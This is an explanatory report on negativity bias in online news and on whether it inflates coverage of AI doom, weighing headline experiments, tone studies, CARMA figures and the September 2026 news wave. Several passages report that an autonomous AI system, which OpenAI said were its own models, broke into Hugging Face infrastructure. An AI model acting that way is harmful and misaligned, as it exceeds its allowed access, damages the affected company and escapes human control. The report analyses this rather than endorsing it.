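They also averaged the counts differently. Watson and colleagues used the logarithm of the number of shares, which limits the influence of a few very widely shared articles. Talaga and colleagues compared ordinary averages, which such articles can dominate. Suppose that two negative articles get 20 shares each, while two positive ones get 2 and 100. The ordinary average is 20 for the negative articles and 51 for the positive ones. On the logarithmic measure, the negative articles average 20 and the positive ones about 16. Both teams could be right if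 positive articles are occasionally shared very widely while negative articles do well more consistently.

Talaga and colleagues attribute the differing results mainly to the choice of outlets. In their data, negativity helped some outlets and hurt others, so a study of a few outlets could easily find an effect in either direction. The headline tests on 398 platforms are consistent with this. This explanation seems the most convincing, but confirming it would require applying the same definition of negativity and averaging method to both sets of data.

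The Upworthy headline tests have a stronger causal design than the two Facebook studies. Neither Facebook study randomised anything, so they cannot show what would happen if an outlet made its posts more negative. The Upworthy tests provide some evidence about the effect of rewording a headline, but they did not test the effect of replacing cheerful stories with grim ones.

### Individual readers and personalised feeds

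Averages across outlets or headlines also hide differences between readers. Upworthy's records contain totals for each headline, so they can't show whether everyone slightly prefers negative wording or a few people strongly prefer it.

Noh and Soroka (2025), in *Negativity Biases Online*, followed roughly 25,000 users of SmartNews, a news app, over six months. Their data include every story shown in a user's feed and which ones the user opened. The full feed matters because a person who opens ten negative stories and ten positive ones shows no obvious preference if the feed offered equal numbers of each, but a clear preference for bad news if it offered four times as many positive stories.

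The researchers found that some users were consistently more drawn to negative stories than others. These differences were partly stable, though moods and events also affect what people read. This agrees with earlier survey research they cite, in which people's choices between negative and positive headlines correlated with their choices three years later.

The same differences appeared in users' feeds, because the app's recommendation algorithm selects stories partly based on each user's past choices. A person who often opens negative stories is therefore likely to see more of them. Personalisation can preserve a preference without creating it, and it should do the same for people who prefer good news. The findings don't show that the algorithm makes the average user's news more negative.

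Feeds can still influence what people read. In a randomised experiment on political news, reported in *A Unified Choice Model of News Selection* (2026), articles at the top of a list received 17.8% of clicks and those at the bottom received 7.8%. Articles displaying the most likes received 21%, compared with 7.2% for those displaying the fewest. The researchers assigned positions and likes at random, so article quality can't explain the gaps.

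This makes it difficult to infer people's preferences from their clicks on a personalised feed. If an algorithm puts negative stories at the top because a user opened a few last week, the user will probably open more of them this week, even if they have no particular preference for bad news. Noh and Soroka could account for which stories each user had seen, but an algorithm trained only on clicks could count those caused by its own ranking as evidence of the user's preference.

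## Does media negativity inflate coverage of AI doom?

AI-doom coverage is news about the possibility that AI causes human extinction or permanently escapes human control. It is part of negative AI news, which also covers job losses, fraud, bias and other harms.

People who say media negativity inflates coverage of AI doom may mean that AI news is more negative than other news, that AI doom gets more space than the evidence warrants, or that it gets extra space because audiences like bad news. Each of these claims needs different evidence.

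### Is AI news more negative than other news?

The most direct comparison suggests that media negativity does not inflate coverage of AI doom. In *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) used two language models to rate the tone of articles published by 12 English-language outlets in North America, China, India and the Middle East between January 2022 and September 2024. In North America, 33.1% of AI articles were negative, compared with 40.8% of articles on other subjects. In the other regions, 13% to 15% of AI articles were negative, compared with 15% to 25% of other articles.

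However, the comparison articles are an odd sample of ordinary news. Piper and Pearman searched for "AI" or "artificial intelligence" and kept the articles in which AI was a central topic. They drew the comparison articles from those they excluded, which mentioned AI in passing or matched the search by accident, as reports about Air India did. The paper's appendix shows that they also asked the models how each story portrays AI, a question that doesn't fit a report about an airline. The models may have rated the tone of the whole story instead, but it's unclear how often they did. The result is therefore weak evidence about ordinary news, though it doesn't support the idea that journalists treat AI unusually harshly.

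Piper and Pearman also had the models sum up the moral of each story in one to three keywords. They counted a story as cautionary if the keywords included any of 13 words, such as "risk", "safety" or "trust". The share of AI stories that were cautionary was 15.1 percentage points higher in North America than elsewhere. Adjusting for tone reduced the gap to 5.0 points. Piper and Pearman conclude that the extra caution comes largely from general negativity in North American news rather than greater concern about AI.

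This adjustment probably removes part of what it should measure. Suppose two newspapers cover every other subject equally positively, but one has editors who worry about AI and print many stories about chatbots that give dangerous advice. Those stories have cautionary morals and portray AI negatively. Comparing only stories with the same tone would hide much of the difference between the papers, so a specific worry about AI would look like general negativity.

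The comparison articles provide better evidence of general gloom. The share of negative stories was 18 to 20 points higher in North America than in the other regions for AI articles, and 16 to 26 points higher for comparison articles. If North American journalists were gloomy only about AI, the gap for comparison articles should be much smaller. But this argument still relies on the doubtful tone ratings. The other regions are also not a neutral standard. One of their outlets, *China Daily*, is state-run, and its positive coverage of AI may be little help in judging whether American reporting is accurate.

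### How much AI news is about doom?

Negative AI news is mostly about harms other than AI doom. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, used a language model to look for harms in 31,252 freely available AI articles from six countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. About 40% of the articles reported at least one harm. The model sorted the harms into seven categories, and an article could count towards several.

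Among US articles that reported a harm, 37.3% covered socioeconomic and environmental harms, such as inequality, 31.1% covered malicious use, such as cyberattacks, and 20.0% covered "AI system safety, failures and limitations". This last category includes loss of control, but also everyday failures, such as chatbots with safeguards that break easily. Allaham and colleagues give no separate figure for loss of control. Since only 40% of all the articles reported any harm, the whole category probably appeared in about 8% of them, and doom must account for less than that.

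Piper and Pearman found that in North America, AI stories were most negative when they were about politics, media, entertainment and law, and generally positive when they were about healthcare, finance or computer chips. This also suggests that the negative coverage reflects worries about things like fake images and copyright more than extinction.

### How coverage changed in 2026

Both of those studies end in 2024. More recent figures come from CARMA, a media-measurement firm that rates samples of AI articles from 500 major outlets worldwide. *Perceptions of AI* (Sanchis, 2026) presents CARMA's results for January to June 2026, and *AI Reputation in Media* (Doglu, 2026) summarises those for July to September.

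| | 2025 | January to June 2026 | July to September 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Positive articles | 57% | 47% | 32% |
| Negative articles | 13% | 28% | No figure, but probably at most 36% |
| Share framing AI as a risk, not an opportunity | 28% | 33% | 41% |

The fall in positive coverage over the summer doesn't show that negative coverage rose. The share of articles that CARMA rated as balanced increased from 12% to 32%, more than offsetting the 15-point fall in positive articles. Doglu gives no figure for negative articles. If CARMA kept the same four categories (positive, factual, balanced and negative), factual and negative articles together fell from 41% to 36%, so the negative share could have risen or fallen. The clear increase in negative articles came earlier, between 2025 and the first half of 2026.

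The emotional content of AI coverage did become more fearful. In September, fear and concern made up 38% of the emotional signals CARMA found, exceeding excitement (32%) for the first time.

Before July, little of the increase in negativity seems to have concerned doom. The leading themes in the first half of the year were productivity, the need for guardrails, AI as a trusted partner, and the race between the United States and China. Sanchis also lists 11 kinds of objection to AI in the coverage, from job losses to copyright, and extinction is not among them. Loss of human oversight had been the leading AI risk in 2025, but cybercrime, misinformation, autonomous weapons and surveillance overtook it.

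On 16 July, the AI company Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its infrastructure. Five days later, OpenAI said its own models were responsible. According to Doglu, CARMA found that coverage of the attack grew from a cybersecurity story into a wider one about AI systems beyond human control.

### Does doom get more space than the evidence warrants?

Death statistics provide a standard for how much coverage each cause of death should get. If heart disease caused 30% of a country's deaths but appeared in only 3% of its newspaper stories about deaths, the papers would be under-representing it. Even this standard is debatable, since readers may not want news in proportion to how often events occur.

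Human extinction has no such statistics because it has never happened. The obvious substitute is an estimate of its probability, but AI experts disagree about what that is. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed them to find out why.

If coverage should be proportional to expected deaths, the amount justified for AI doom depends heavily on its estimated probability. In September 2026, ABC reported a former AI researcher's warning of a greater than 10% chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade. With about eight billion people alive, a 10% chance means 800 million expected deaths, or 80 million a year. About 60 million people now die each year from all causes, so this estimate would justify more coverage of AI doom than of all other causes of death combined. A one-in-a-million chance over the same decade would mean 800 expected deaths a year and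 would justify almost no coverage.

Some researchers instead judge coverage against AI's known abilities. Rutgers Bloustein School's *Samuel and Colleagues Examine the Rise of AI Phobia* (2025) describes a study of nearly 70,000 AI headlines and its argument that alarmist news language contributes to fear out of proportion to AI's documented capabilities and implications. This standard suits stories about what AI does today, but it works less well for warnings about future systems, which may have abilities that current systems lack.

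### The news wave of September 2026

In mid-September, AI doom led the American news. Jacob Coxon, who had recently left the AI company Anthropic, had warned publicly about the danger, and leading AI developers were calling for a slowdown. On 14 September, NBC's *Today* opened with "Doomsday warning!", and a guest from *The Atlantic* said that people should be "extremely worried". The next day, ABC's evening news led with President Trump dismissing the warnings as a "hoax".

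Critics on the right and left called the coverage hysterical, but they blamed different people. Fox News' *BROADCAST BIAS* (2026) accuses the networks of trying to scare viewers with forecasts instead of reporting facts. Bonilla (2026), in *ABC, NBC Evening News Lead with AI Doomerism, CBS Brings Nuance*, suspects a media campaign for regulatory capture, in which an industry gets regulation that serves its own interests. He was writing for NewsBusters, a conservative media watchdog. (In the 2022 to 2024 articles, right-leaning US outlets had been the ones whose stories about AI safety centred on mass harm and extinction, while left-leaning outlets wrote about unreliable systems.)

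Bode (2026), in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, is hostile to both Trump and the technology companies. He argues that the companies promote doomsday talk because it makes their products seem more powerful and distracts from harms such as pollution and damage to workers. He thinks news organisations go along with it because it lets them chase clicks without challenging the rich and powerful.

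These accusations would need different kinds of evidence. If the networks simply like to frighten people, they should cover other subjects the same way. If the aim is regulatory capture, the rules they favour should suit the largest AI companies, and if the aim is clicks, the stories should attract more readers. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) responds to Bode's claim that doomsday talk helps the industry with a simpler explanation. It suggests that hype and fear grew together because ChatGPT attracted interest and investment, and the faster development that followed made more people worry about extinction.

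The main defence of the coverage is that it followed real events. AI models had attacked a company, and people who build AI were asking for a slowdown. A newsroom that ignored that request would have missed an important story, whether or not the developers were right. Bode says the press told people that software had gained human-level awareness and was about to kill everyone, but the NBC and ABC broadcasts that Fox News quotes were more restrained. They reported warnings and a cyberattack, and the quoted passages don't mention awareness.

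Fox News may still be right about NBC's wording, even if the story deserved to lead the programme. "Doomsday warning!" and "AI developers call for slowdown" could introduce the same report, but the first is more frightening.

News organisations may also neglect a risk until something happens and then cover it heavily. CARMA's findings fit this pattern, because loss of human oversight was no longer the leading risk in the months just before the Hugging Face attack. The danger presumably existed before July. Coverage may have been too light in the spring and too heavy in September, in which case a study of only one of those periods would be misleading.

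### Does audience demand explain the coverage?

Piper and Pearman, Allaham and colleagues, and CARMA all counted what outlets published. Such counts can't show whether audiences wanted more stories about AI doom, or whether editors published them to meet that demand. The headline experiments at Upworthy and elsewhere tested negative wording in general and did not compare doom headlines with other headlines about AI. So none of these studies directly supports the claim that audience demand inflates coverage of AI doom.

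The indirect evidence is mixed. Fearful words in headlines slightly lowered clicks at Upworthy, so frightening headlines don't necessarily attract readers. If people want bad news because it is useful, extinction should interest them less than job losses, because they can do so little about it. If surprise draws them, a warning from people who build AI should attract attention at first, but less each time it is repeated.

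Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction have not led to lasting public action. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and see no connection between extinction and their own lives. They argue that public concern about AI rises when messages are about closer harms, such as those to jobs, relationships and mental health. This is some evidence against a strong appetite for doom, but public action takes much more effort than reading, so people might read many articles about extinction without acting.

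The September wave could also have a supply-side explanation, a change in what sources tell journalists. In the first half of 2026, chief executives made up 30% of the commentators in CARMA's articles, and other senior executives another 25%. Coverage with comments from chief executives was more positive than coverage with comments from any other group. When AI developers start warning about their own technology, the news will become more alarming even if audiences' tastes haven't changed. A dispute between the president and a powerful industry would also be news in any case.

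### What do stories about doom do to people's beliefs?

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) report three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. They showed participants different accounts of AI's risks and measured their concerns. Accounts of existential risk made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about current harms. Overall, participants worried more about current problems, such as bias, misinformation and job losses, than about extinction.

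The experiments show that such stories can change beliefs, but not whether the new beliefs are more accurate. Becoming more worried would make a person better informed only if they had underestimated the danger. Brief online experiments also cannot show what weeks of similar headlines would do. Repetition might strengthen the effect, or people might get used to the warnings.

The results are evidence against the complaint that talk of extinction distracts individuals from present harms, but institutions may behave differently. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments do not settle whether such talk affects funding, expertise and regulators' attention. News broadcasts have limited time, so a report about extinction can displace one about biased hiring software, even if viewers would have worried about both.

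Public opinion doesn't simply follow the tone of the news, either. Marketing-Interactive's *Public trust in AI rises as media becomes more sceptical, CARMA finds* reports that public trust in AI rose from 26% in 2025 to 30% in 2026, while signs of trust in AI in media coverage fell from 35% to 26%. These figures predate the September wave, and people's own use of AI may have influenced them more than what they read about it.

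Few researchers have studied the subject. In *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025) reviewed 251 publications on public attitudes to AI. They found that the empirical studies contained almost nothing on artificial general intelligence, usually understood as AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. Only 3.2% of the publications analysed news media.

### Would biased coverage mean that the risk is small?

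Even if researchers proved that the news exaggerates AI doom, this would not settle how large the risk is. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief in the light of evidence, shows why:

odds after seeing the coverage = odds before × P(coverage if the risk is large) / P(coverage if the risk is small)

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 5% chance that the risk from AI is large, which is odds of 1 to 19. She sees a week of alarming headlines and assumes they are four times as likely if the risk is large as if it is not. Her odds rise to 4 to 19, or about 17%. She then learns that editors would have run the same headlines either way. The headlines are therefore not evidence about the risk, and she should return to 5%. She has no reason to go lower, because the editors' bias is not evidence that AI is safe.

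She should also keep any facts in the biased coverage. OpenAI's statement that its models attacked Hugging Face is evidence of what those models can do, even if a broadcaster repeated it only to frighten people. To estimate the risk itself, she would need to know what AI systems can do, how they behave in tests, and how reliably people can stop them.
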